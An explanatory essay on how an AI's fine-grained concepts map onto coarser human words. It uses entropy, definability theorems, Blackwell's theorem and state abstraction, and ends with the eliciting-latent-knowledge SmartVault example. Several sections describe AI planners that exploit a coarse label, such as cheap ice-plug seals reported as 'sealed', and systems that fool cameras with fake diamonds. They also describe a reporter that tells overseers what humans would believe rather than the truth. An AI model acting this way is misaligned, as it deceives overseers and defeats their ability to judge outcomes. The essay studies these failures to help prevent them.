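# Translating a machine's finer concepts into coarser human ones

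## What it means for a machine's concepts to refine human ones

An AI system that learns from data builds an internal model of what the data describe. The model sorts situations in the way that best helps the system predict or act, and nothing in the training makes its categories match human words. A system that monitors the air in an office building might distinguish dozens of conditions that the people inside would all call "stuffy". If it reports only that the air is stuffy, they can't tell which of those conditions it detected.

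The mismatch matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, because the overseers of a capable system often have to rely on its reports. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. One part of ELK, ontology identification, is the task of finding the correct translation from the machine's model into the human one. This is easier if we know beforehand what counts as a correct translation and how much it would lose. Most of the tools for working that out come from logic, information theory and the philosophy of science.

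### Vocabularies as ways of sorting

A vocabulary sorts states, each a complete way things might be, into groups. Two states belong to the same group when every term in the vocabulary applies to both or to neither. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2026) describes a common approach in logic that treats questions the same way: each question divides the possible states into groups, one for each complete answer. A vocabulary is then a set of questions one can ask about a state.

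Vocabulary A refines vocabulary B when A distinguishes every pair of states that B distinguishes. Each group in A then lies wholly inside one group of B, and B is a coarsening of A. Suppose the office system distinguishes five conditions: fresh air, a build-up of carbon dioxide, mould spores, glue vapour and road dust. Its vocabulary refines that of the occupants, who call the first condition "fresh" and the other four "stuffy".

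Refinement guarantees that a translation map exists. This is a function that takes each state in the machine's model to the state in the human model that correctly describes it. For example, it maps both air containing mould spores and air containing road dust to "stuffy". The map can't be reversed, because "stuffy" doesn't specify what is in the air.

Philosophers call this relation supervenience. In van Benthem's formulation, one set of properties supervenes on another when any two situations alike in the second are also alike in the first. A standard example is the claim that mental states supervene on physical ones. Saying that machine concepts refine human ones means that human descriptions supervene on the machine's. This assumption guarantees that a map from the machine's descriptions to human ones exists, but it doesn't show how to find it.

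### What the coarse word loses

The standard measure of the loss is the conditional entropy of the fine state given the coarse word:

H(fine | coarse) = −Σ p(f, c) · log₂ p(f | c)

The sum runs over every pair of a fine state f and a coarse word c that can occur together. Here p(f, c) is the probability of the pair, and p(f | c) is the probability of the fine state for someone who has heard the word. The sum is measured in bits, where a bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

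Suppose the air is certainly stuffy and the four causes are equally likely. Then p(f, c) and p(f | c) are both 1/4 for each cause. Since log₂(1/4) is −2, the four terms are each 1/4 × 2 and add up to 2 bits. Someone who hears "stuffy" therefore needs answers to two well-chosen yes-or-no questions to learn which cause the system has identified.

The figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to danger. If the air is fresh nine days in ten, the average loss falls to 0.2 bits, but the loss on a stuffy day is still 2 bits. If road dust accounts for 97% of stuffy days and each other cause for 1%, the loss on a stuffy day is only about 0.24 bits, even though one of the rare causes may require an evacuation. Entropy measures how uncertain the listener remains, but the harm from that uncertainty depends on the choices the listener faces.

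The same measure gives a test of refinement. Ignoring states with zero probability, H(coarse | fine) is zero exactly when the fine state always determines the coarse word. The loss is then H(fine) − H(coarse).

### What combinations of words can add

The occupants can build a composed description out of terms they already have, and the simplest way is with "and", "or" and "not". Given k yes-or-no terms, a complete description is a string of k answers, and there are 2^k such strings. Twenty terms give at most 1,048,576 groups. The real number is usually lower because some strings describe nothing. For example, no room is both empty and crowded.

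A million groups sounds like plenty, but their number matters less than where the boundaries fall. Here are the four stuffy states again, with three things an occupant could say about them (the entries are stipulations for the example, not building science):

| Machine state | Damp | Smelly | Would clear if someone opened a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | no | no | yes |
| Mould spores | yes | yes | no |
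| Glue vapour | no | yes | yes |
| Road dust | no | no | no |

"Damp" and "smelly" split the four states into three groups. "Damp and smelly" picks out mould, "smelly and not damp" picks out glue, and carbon dioxide and road dust share the third group. The loss drops from 2 bits to 0.5, because half the time the state is in the third group and the listener needs one more bit to identify it.

Combining these two words with "and", "or" and "not" cannot distinguish carbon dioxide from dust. If two states agree on A and B, they also agree on "not A", "A and B", "A or B", and any longer combination of these. Van Benthem similarly observes that whoever has the answers to questions A and B already has the answer to "A and B". Adding eighteen more terms doesn't help unless at least one of them distinguishes carbon dioxide from dust.

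Richer combinations can distinguish more states. A quantity such as "how damp" separates two rooms that are both damp. A relation such as "stuffier than the room next door" separates two days on which both rooms are stuffy. The conditional in the last column of the table separates carbon dioxide from dust, as would a statement of cause such as "the traffic is making it stuffy". Each of these helps only when it adds a fact that the earlier answers left open. The occupants cannot tell two states apart if the states agree on every quantity, relation, cause and conditional that the occupants can express.

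### When old terms can define a new one

For over a century, logicians have studied a general version of the question of whether human terms can express a given machine distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alessandro Padoa with a test, published in 1900, for showing that a theory does not define a new term by means of the old ones. The test is to describe two situations that both obey the theory and agree on every old term but differ on the new one.

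If addition is the only old term, for example, the usual rules for "less than" on the real numbers do not define it. These rules are that "less than" puts the numbers in a line and that adding the same number to both sides preserves it. Padoa's test shows that they are not enough, because reversing the line, so that 5 comes before 3, changes "less than" while every sum stays the same and both rules still hold.

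The reversal fails once multiplication is added to the old terms. A further rule requires that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserve the order. The reversed line breaks this rule because −1 would count as positive, but −1 times −1 is 1, which would count as negative. With multiplication, order can also be defined explicitly. The lecture slides *Three classical theorems* give the definition: a is less than b exactly when some nonzero number z satisfies a + z² = b. This definition uses "there is a number such that", which no string of yes-or-no answers about a and b separately could replace.

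Evert Beth proved in 1953 that the example follows a general pattern in first-order languages. These languages have "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" range over individual things. If a theory in such a language leaves exactly one way to apply the new term once the old terms are fixed, then some formula in the old terms defines the new one. So whenever the new term can't be defined in the old ones, Padoa's test can show this, because some pair of situations agrees on the old terms and differs on the new one.

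Van Benthem reports a version for questions that is close to an overseer's position. Given some background information, the answers to a set of questions always settle a further question if and only if the background information implies that the further question is equivalent to a formula built from the terms of the others. So if the answers to human questions always settle whether the machine's term applies, there is a description of that term composed of human terms.

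Beth's theorem should be applied to ordinary speech with caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it fails for second-order languages, in which "all" and "some" can range over properties as well as things, and *Beth definability* on Kris Yotam's wiki adds that it fails if one considers only finite models. English also has words such as "most" and "many" that go beyond first-order logic, and van Benthem leaves open whether the results extend to them. The theorem requires the observable facts to fix what the theoretical terms apply to, and he remarks that in empirical science they seldom do. A listener restricted to observable terms should therefore expect to be unable to express many of the machine's distinctions.

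### Naming a thing by what it does

The philosopher David Lewis was more hopeful, partly because he allowed a wider range of terms in definitions. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he argued against the prevailing view that a new scientific theory's terms usually cannot be defined using older ones. He counted as old any term people understood before the theory, including "because" and "it is a law that". He did not intend to define the new terms in a special language of observation.

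Lewis first writes the theory as one long sentence. He then replaces each new term with a variable, which leaves a description of a set of roles in old terms only. Finally, he defines the new terms as names for the things that fill those roles. One of his examples is a theory that posits hormones, described as substances of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. The names of the hormones have a meaning even before biochemists find out which substances they are.

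Lewis (1972) gives a plainer illustration in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. A detective tells the people gathered in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. Nobody has used those names before, but everyone understands them by the end of the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z.

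An office worker can do the same with "whatever makes these people cough". If road dust is the cause, the phrase refers to road dust, even if the worker has no concept of it.

Lewis required that exactly one thing (or one set of things, for several roles) fill the role. If a second trio also fitted the detective's story, Lewis would call the story false and say that "X" names nobody, because nobody is *the* occupant of a role that two people fill. Rudolf Carnap's earlier treatment let the terms name the members of some fitting set without settling which, but Lewis thought this made theories look too much like mere calculating devices. Under Lewis's condition, if glue vapour and road dust are each making the office workers cough, the phrase names nothing. The speaker can tighten it to "whatever makes the people by the window cough, and nobody else". Lewis pointed out that strengthening a theory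 makes it less likely that two things fit it but more likely that nothing does.

A theory's terms can still refer if the theory contains small errors. If the detective said Y was in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, Lewis would let the names refer to the people who best fit the story, provided they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, grants that nothing seems to decide which parts of a theory belong to a term's definition, but argues that this vagueness does not normally affect what the term refers to.

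Lewis observed that a name introduced by a role usually picks out different things in different possible situations. "Whatever makes these people cough" refers to road dust on a dusty day and to spores on a mouldy one. The report "the thing that makes these people cough is in the air" is true on both days, so it alone does not distinguish them. But once people can refer to the cause, they can ask whether it settles on the desks overnight or whether the filter catches it, and the answers may well differ between dust and spores.

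### Unsayable and merely unreadable

A listener may be unable to understand a distinction between two machine states for either of two reasons. The states may agree on everything human terms can express, so no description in those terms can separate them, however long it is. Or a correct description may exist, but one that nobody could read.

Suppose the condition is that an odd number of the twenty yes-or-no terms apply. Written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each giving all twenty answers, it has 524,288 entries. Someone who can refer to quantities can write it in half a line, as "an odd number of these twenty apply". Most conditions have no such shortcut. If all 1,048,576 groups are available, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to choose which groups a condition covers, and no system of shorthand has enough short strings for them all. More than half of the conditions need at least a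 million bits, or roughly 130,000 characters at eight bits each.

In discussing reductionism, van Benthem points out that an explicit definition may exist and still be too unwieldy for bounded human agents to use. He suggests that a reduction constrains people only if they can grasp it. Beth's theorem guarantees that a definition exists, but not that it is short enough to read.

If a description in human terms is merely long, people can coin a word for it. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proper definition must let a speaker replace any sentence containing the new word with an equivalent one that lacks it, and must not make any new claims in the old vocabulary provable. Such a word shortens sentences but picks out no group that the old vocabulary couldn't already describe. If Padoa's test reveals two states that agree on every human term, an abbreviation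 won't help, and the listener needs a new term, learned from examples or tied to an instrument.

### Where refinement fails

All of this assumed that the machine draws every distinction people draw, and then some. That can be false in two ways.

The two vocabularies may cut across each other, each drawing distinctions the other lacks. Suppose the office system sorts smoke by particle size and concentration, while the occupants sort it by source, such as a toaster or a cigarette. If both sources can produce the same readings, the system groups together smoke that the occupants distinguish. H(coarse | fine) is then above zero, and no translation map exists, because a single machine state would need two different human descriptions. From its own model, the system can at most estimate the probability of each description.

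An outsider who knew both vocabularies could still sort the states using both at once, producing what van Benthem calls their joint refinement. This requires both vocabularies to describe the same set of states. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that some successive scientific theories lack such a shared set. He held that no common language exists into which anyone could fully translate both theories, and that each contains some statements that the other's language cannot express. If an AI's model stood in that relation to ours, there would be no shared set of states to sort.

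The other failure is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary refinement. A human term may conflate two quantities that the machine distinguishes. The best-known case is Newton's "mass", which he defined, as *Most Famous Equation* (2013) quotes, as the quantity of matter, arising from density and volume jointly. Special relativity offers two candidates for what the word referred to. Rest mass, m, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass is M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* discusses a letter in which Einstein advised against calling M the mass of a moving body. The two are equal for a body at rest and differ by less than one part in a trillion at the speed of an airliner, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them. At 60% of the speed of light, M is 25% larger than m.

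Kuhn held that the reference of "mass" changed between Newton and Einstein. *Meaning spaces* recounts that he called the usual derivation of Newton's laws from Einstein's at low speeds spurious. The philosopher Hartry Field offered a different account in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as being that no fact settles which of two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass", and that the word partially referred to both. A Newtonian sentence about mass is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value.

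The physicist Matt Strassler points out that "momentum is mass times velocity" stays true in relativity if "mass" means relativistic mass (M). It is false if "mass" means rest mass (m). The sentence "a body's mass is the same for every observer" is true of m and false of M. Neither sentence has a definite truth value, but a Newtonian who asserts both together says something definitely false, because no single quantity makes both true.

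Two quantities nearly fit what Newtonian theory says about mass, and neither fits perfectly. Under Lewis's rule, if neither fits better than the other, then the Newtonian term "mass" named nothing. Field's proposal is less harsh, because a sentence keeps its truth value if it has the same one on both readings of "mass". Nearly everything a Newtonian engineer needed to say meets that condition.

Field seems right to treat relativistic mass as a serious candidate for what the Newtonian word "mass" meant. One could object, since Strassler thinks the case for relativistic mass is inconsistent, that rest mass was the only candidate. The Newtonian word would then simply have meant rest mass, and "momentum is mass times velocity" would simply have been false. But whether relativistic mass is useful to physicists now is a separate question from what earlier usage settled, and the momentum formula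 was as central to that usage as the constancy of mass.

A system that tracks both rest mass and relativistic mass still has no correct answer for a Newtonian who asks whether a particle's mass has gone up. It would first have to find out which quantity the question is about, and the Newtonian can't specify one because Newtonian physics doesn't distinguish them.

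## How a lost distinction can change the right decision

Newtonian engineers could use one word for two quantities because nothing they built depended on the difference. Other lost distinctions are expensive.

Suppose an overseer at a port decides which containers sail. A monitoring system reports on the seals, and the overseer ships every container that it reports as "sealed". The system's own model distinguishes containers with a welded seal from containers with an ice plug that melts in transit. The payoffs are as follows:

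| Action | Weld | Ice plug |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | +10 | −1000 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who knew about the ice would hold the container. The difference between weld and ice is therefore a safety-relevant distinction, meaning a difference between two states that would change what an informed overseer should do.

Say that 0.5% of "sealed" containers have ice plugs. Shipping on the coarse report is then worth, on average,

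0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−1000) = 4.95

Holding is worth nothing, so the overseer is right to ship. With the finer report, the overseer would ship the containers with welded seals and hold the rest, for an expected value of 0.995 × 10 = 9.95 per container. Losing the distinction lowers the expected value by 5 per container, so an inspection that reveals the type of seal is worth up to that much.

Shipping on the coarse report is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 101 plugs, or just under 1%, are ice. At that share, the expected loss from ice equals the expected gain from welds.

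### When a planner chooses the seals

Now let a planner, a program that searches for cheap ways to prepare containers, look for plans that count as "sealed". Ice costs less than welding, and the share of ice plugs rises to 30%. Every report of "sealed" is still true. An overseer who keeps shipping on it now gets

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1000) = −293

Even a small search can do damage. Suppose each candidate plan has an independent 0.5% chance of using ice, and ice is always cheapest. A planner that takes the cheapest of 71 candidates chooses ice about 30% of the time. One that takes the cheaper of just two chooses it 0.9975% of the time, which is slightly past the break-even point. This happens even if the planner has no model of the overseer's blind spot. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping whatever scores well is enough to make a rare error common,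 and that a larger pool of candidates exposes rarer errors.

Most of the loss comes from relying on an old frequency. An overseer who knew that the share had reached 30% would hold everything and get 0, compared with 7 with the finer report. An overseer who knows the current share never loses more than about 9.90 per container from the missing distinction, whatever the share is. A larger loss requires both a coarse word and an outdated belief about what it covers.

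The averages people learn for a coarse term hold only while nothing selects among the finer states the term covers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The containers come closest to the one called extremal, in which strong optimisation leads away from the typical cases where the regularity held.

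A score's good track record gives little protection against bad decisions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs, two produced 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the generator's ordinary output, the score's correlation with acceptability is about 0.88. But an optimiser that always picks the highest-scoring output picks the third every time, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

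A detail that the score leaves out is especially likely to be lost when preserving it takes resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that optimises a proxy covering only some of the attributes people care about, under a limit on which states are feasible. It proves that if the optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. "Sealed" leaves out how long the seal lasts, so a planner that can save money by making the seal less durable has an incentive to keep doing so.

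Selection doesn't always hurt, though. If welds were cheaper than ice, the same search would push the share of ice plugs below 0.5%. In Wahi's simple case, a score is too high by the same amount for every output and still ranks them all correctly. The strength of the search matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that when a reward is specified with a limited number of bits, a capable enough optimiser brings about catastrophe, while a sufficiently constrained one can improve on the present. At the port, the outcome depends on whether the cheaper states called "sealed" also tend to be the more dangerous ones, which an overseer can't check without knowing what those states are.

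### Restoring the distinction that matters

The system can repair its report without a new word by combining existing ones to describe a container as "sealed by ice that melts above 0 °C". An overseer who knows that the voyage passes through warm weather can then make the right decision. This works whether ice plugs make up 0.5% or 30% of the containers, because the overseer no longer relies on an average. But it depends on humans already having separate terms for ice and steel.

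The system doesn't need to report most of the other detail in its model. Suppose half the welds are red and half are grey. Once the overseer knows that a seal is a weld, learning its colour provides a full bit of information but doesn't help with the decision, which is to sail either way. Learning whether a seal is weld or ice provides only 0.045 bits, because one of the two makes up just 0.5% of seals. A reporting system that ranked details by information content would therefore put colour ahead of the distinction that affects the decision.

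Which distinctions matter also depends on the circumstances. On a route that stays below freezing, the ice plug holds as well as the weld. If the port hires someone to repaint the red welds, their colour starts to matter, though not for safety.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved that report A is at least as useful as report B for every possible decision exactly when B is a garbling of A. This means that someone who has only A could produce B from it, perhaps by rolling dice, without observing anything more about the world. "Sealed" is a garbling of "weld or ice, and which", since anyone with the finer report can drop the detail.

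In symbols, let each report be a matrix K whose columns give the probability of each message in each state. B is a garbling of A when some matrix G, whose columns are also lists of probabilities, satisfies

K(B) = G · K(A)

By Blackwell's theorem, B is a garbling of A exactly when A is at least as good as B for every decision maker, whatever the payoffs and the initial probabilities of the states. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* why one direction is easy. Someone who receives A can garble it into B and act as they would have acted on B, so A can't leave them worse off.

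The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proves it for two possible states and leaves the general case open. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for finitely many outcomes, then removes that restriction.

When a machine's vocabulary refines a human one, translating the machine's report into human terms can lose information but can't add any. The finer report is therefore at least as good for everybody, but the coarse report can be just as good for a particular decision, as "sealed" is on the freezing route.

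In many pairs of reports, each is better than the other for some decisions. One such pair is a report on where a container is going and a report on what is inside it. Counting bits doesn't settle which report to prefer, as an example from Rauh and colleagues shows. An agent faces three possible states. In one, no action brings a reward, and in each of the other two, a different action brings a reward of 1. One source leaves an average of 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the state and lets the agent get an average reward of 1/2. Another leaves only about 0.91 bits, but the agent's average reward is 3/8. The second source gives more information about whether the agent is in the state where its choice makes no difference.

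The theorem assumes that the decision maker knows the relevant probabilities and makes the best use of each report. A port with ten thousand categories of seal and a few dozen records would have to guess most of the probabilities. For this reason, people often use coarser descriptions of states when data are scarce, as Jiang, Kulesza and Singh note in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

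The comparison also assumes a fixed population of containers, but a planner can change that population in response to the report. If the overseer starts to ship only what the system calls "welded", the planner switches to the cheapest weld that fits the label, which may cover only half the seam. Naming more of what people care about helps, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimising the agent's values is still catastrophic.

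### Merging states when decisions follow one another

For a single choice, an overseer can merge all the states that call for the same action. This can fail when one decision affects later ones. Researchers usually model such sequences of decisions as Markov decision processes, which specify the states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it and then following a given policy, with later rewards sometimes counted for less.

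*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) groups earlier proposals for merging states under five criteria. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, restates them. The table lists the criteria from strictest to loosest.

| Two states may share a label if they agree on | Is the best plan for the merged states also best for the original ones? |
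|---|---|
| The reward for each action, and its chance of leading to each merged group | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action, given the best choices afterwards | Yes |
| Which action is best, and its value | Yes |
| Which action is best | Not always |

States that meet the strictest criterion are called bisimilar. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes them as behaviourally equivalent, because whatever can be done in the original process can also be done in the merged version.

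To see how the loosest criterion fails, suppose welds can be thick or thin. Shipping is the best action for both, but shipping a thick-welded container earns 10 and shipping a thin-welded one earns 2. The overseer at the dock only needs to know that a container is welded, but the port's buyer must choose between thick-welded containers at 5 each and thin-welded ones at 1. The thick-welded ones are better because they make a profit of 5 each, while the thin-welded ones make 1. If the records list containers only as "welded" and half of past containers were of each kind, the buyer values every container at 6. The thin-welded ones then seem to make a profit of 5 and the thick-welded ones 1, so the buyer picks the wrong supplier. Keeping the value of the best action in the records would have prevented this mistake.

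Keeping the value of *every* action preserves more. Take two welded containers that each earn 10 if shipped, one with machine parts and one with vaccines. Holding the parts costs nothing, while holding the vaccines costs 400. Both containers have the same best action with the same value, so they can share a label under the fourth criterion in the table. Then the port closes, and the only alternative to holding a container is to send it by lorry, at a net loss of 30 for either one. The parts should wait and the vaccines should go by road, but the overseer can't tell from the shared label which is which. Someone who may have to overrule a system's first choice needs to know what the alternatives are worth.

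Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world where each state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Keeping the value of every action requires X, Y and the colour, because one action is penalised more in some colours than in others. Keeping the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Keeping the best action alone requires only X, but a standard planner given only X finds a policy that performs worse in the full world. The counter is unnecessary in all three cases.

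Exact agreement is rare outside such examples. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies merging states that are only nearly alike, and shows that the resulting loss is bounded. That is reassuring when merging two welds whose payoffs differ by a few pennies, but not when merging a weld with an ice plug, because the payoffs from shipping them differ by 1010.

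### Who can know which distinctions matter

The looser criteria allow the shortest reports, but an overseer seldom knows enough at the start to apply them. Jong and Stone propose ignoring a feature if the states it separates share the same best action, and their test requires a policy that has already been learned. Walsh and colleagues admit that discovering which states have the same value can take a daunting amount of time, because it involves solving the original problem. The answer then comes too late for the original decision, though it can still help with similar ones.

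Their cautious method for reusing it keeps every feature that mattered in any of a sample of past problems. They warn that these features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new problem is rare. At the port, where 0.5% of sealed containers have ice plugs, a record of 300 sealed containers has a 22% chance of including no ice plugs. Anyone who chose the reporting terms from such a record would see no reason to mention ice.

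Testing by average performance has a similar weakness. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) ask how much history an agent built on a language model needs to carry forward. They search for short programs that update a compact record at each step, and keep those that still let the agent complete its tasks. Across ten families of tasks in two simulated environments, the records cut the model's average input by up to 71%. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

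So a record can lose a lot of detail without detectable harm to ordinary performance. But a drop of half a point, the original frequency of ice plugs, would fall well within that interval. If one failure costs as much as a hundred successes earn, as it does at the port, a record can pass a test of average success and still omit the one distinction the overseer needed.

The system's model contains the distinction between weld and ice, while the overseer knows what a lost cargo costs, so the overseer could state the payoffs and ask the system to report any difference that would change the choice. That works if the payoffs cover the relevant outcome and the system reports honestly. An overseer who can't rely on either condition could ask for every distinction the system draws. By Blackwell's theorem, having them all is at least as good for any decision as having only some, but no one would have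 time to read the answer.

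## Finding the translation in the SmartVault example

The overseer at the port only needed to tell weld from ice, and could act safely once a system correctly reported which it was. But people can't easily train a system to report correctly on things they can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this difficulty with a thought experiment about a vault. Their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case.

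The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A camera films the room. The owner can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions with the best predicted rating.

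Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could select that sequence. Extra cameras help, but a capable enough planner might fool them all.

The vault owner's words are fine-grained enough, unlike "sealed" in the port example. The question of whether the diamond is still there has a clear answer, and the danger is that the system gives the wrong one.

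The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation in order to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, another network that reads this computation and answers questions about it. If the reporter's answers are correct, the search can discard every plan that ends with the diamond gone.

### From positions to places

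To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Given some evidence, the net yields probabilities for every variable's values. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is there.

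Translation is simple in this case. The reporter goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the human's places contains that position. A pack moves, so the reporter also has to work out which positions are inside it, which it can do from the predictor's variables.

The predictor's concepts subdivide the human's, so an answer in human terms omits a lot of detail. Suppose the room measures 10 by 10 by 3 metres and each position is a one-centimetre cube. "Inside the SmartVault" then covers 300 million positions. If they are equally likely, the answer leaves out about 28 bits of information about the diamond's position, none of which matter to an owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is safe.

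### Two reporters with the same loss

People train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, so the human labellers can follow everything that happens. Training lowers the reporter's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labellers' answers.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this process might produce. A direct translator applies the translation map to the predictor's own variables. A human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?":

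| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

Labellers can judge the first two cases correctly, so cases like these make up the training set. Both reporters match every label, so they have identical loss and training could produce either one.

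A few labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If the labellers misjudge 10 cases in 10,000, the human simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator disagrees with the 10 incorrect labels. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because the problem seems hard enough without errors.

### How the detour through the video loses the distinction

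In an earlier formal version of the problem, the human's world model consists of a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the evidence each history would produce, such as a video. The machine has its own S′, P′ and O′, with the same set of possible evidence. The translation map c takes each machine history to a human one. For a question q and evidence ω, the human simulator and the direct translator compute, respectively:

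HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Answer turns a probability distribution over human histories into a reply. HumanAnswer updates the human's beliefs on the evidence, while IntendedAnswer updates the machine's beliefs and then translates the result. The two can differ on the same evidence. In the vault, the evidence includes the list of actions, which the machine's model may connect with tampering that a human would miss.

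HumanAnswer amounts to using an indirect map from machine histories to human ones:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The map c* generates the video that a machine history would produce, then finds the human histories that would explain it. In one machine history, a cat is in a room. In another, someone has hacked the camera to show the same cat. The correct map c sends the first to "real" and the second to "fake". If the human thinks one such video in a million comes from a hacked camera, c* gives "real" a probability of 0.999999 in both cases.

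The human's model already allows for faked images, so nobody needs a new word. The indirect map loses the distinction because it goes through the video, which is the same in both histories.

### Why refinement doesn't identify the map

If the machine's concepts strictly refine human ones, a correct map from the first to the second exists, but it still has to be found. Christiano and colleagues, however, admit that they can't specify what the translating functions should do or say why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model each correspond to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's.

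Suppose the machine distinguishes 1,000 states, and people can correctly label 980 of them as "diamond in the vault" or "diamond gone". Then 2^20, or 1,048,576, maps agree with every label. Only one is correct, and the human simulator uses one of the others. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the remaining 20 states are the ones people misjudge.

### When people adopt the machine's model

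Christiano and colleagues first look for ways to label harder cases. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the attack, so a reporter that imitates this observer will get the label wrong. A reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses will match the labels, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

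AI assistants could teach people more physics. But training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take much more computation than training the predictor itself.

A more speculative proposal is imitative generalization. It searches for the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions, penalizing each change according to how improbable people find it. People then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results.

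This fails if the best net drops the familiar terms. A net that tracks only atoms may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopt it could predict the video but not know how to tell whether a theft took place. It would be even worse if the net kept a variable called "diamond" but its meaning changed without anyone noticing.

Under strict refinement, the atoms still determine where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe, along with a renderer that shows us walking around and talking. The right correspondence between the code and everyday life might be obvious to people once they found it, but their report offers no general procedure for confirming that a correspondence is right. People could learn the machine's entire vocabulary and still have to search for c.

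### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training can add a regularizer, a penalty on something other than wrong answers. One option is to penalize complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans understand the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

Those definitions can grow as the machine's vocabulary gets finer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 100 million bits to describe. A direct translator takes 10 million if the predictor works with rigid bodies, and each further layer, from molecules to atoms to fields, adds 40 million. At the level of atoms, the translator takes 90 million bits and still has the lower penalty. At the level of fields, it takes 130 million, so the simulator has the lower penalty, because its size depends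 only on how humans think. Christiano and colleagues concede that the layers can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But the problem arises as soon as there are enough layers to make the translator larger than the simulator. Training a reporter for just one question doesn't avoid this, because a single definition can become longer than the simulator's description.

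A reporter that translated by matching the two models would have to contain the human model, which is most of what a simulator needs, plus the information required to match them. That extra information may be small, since both models describe the same world.

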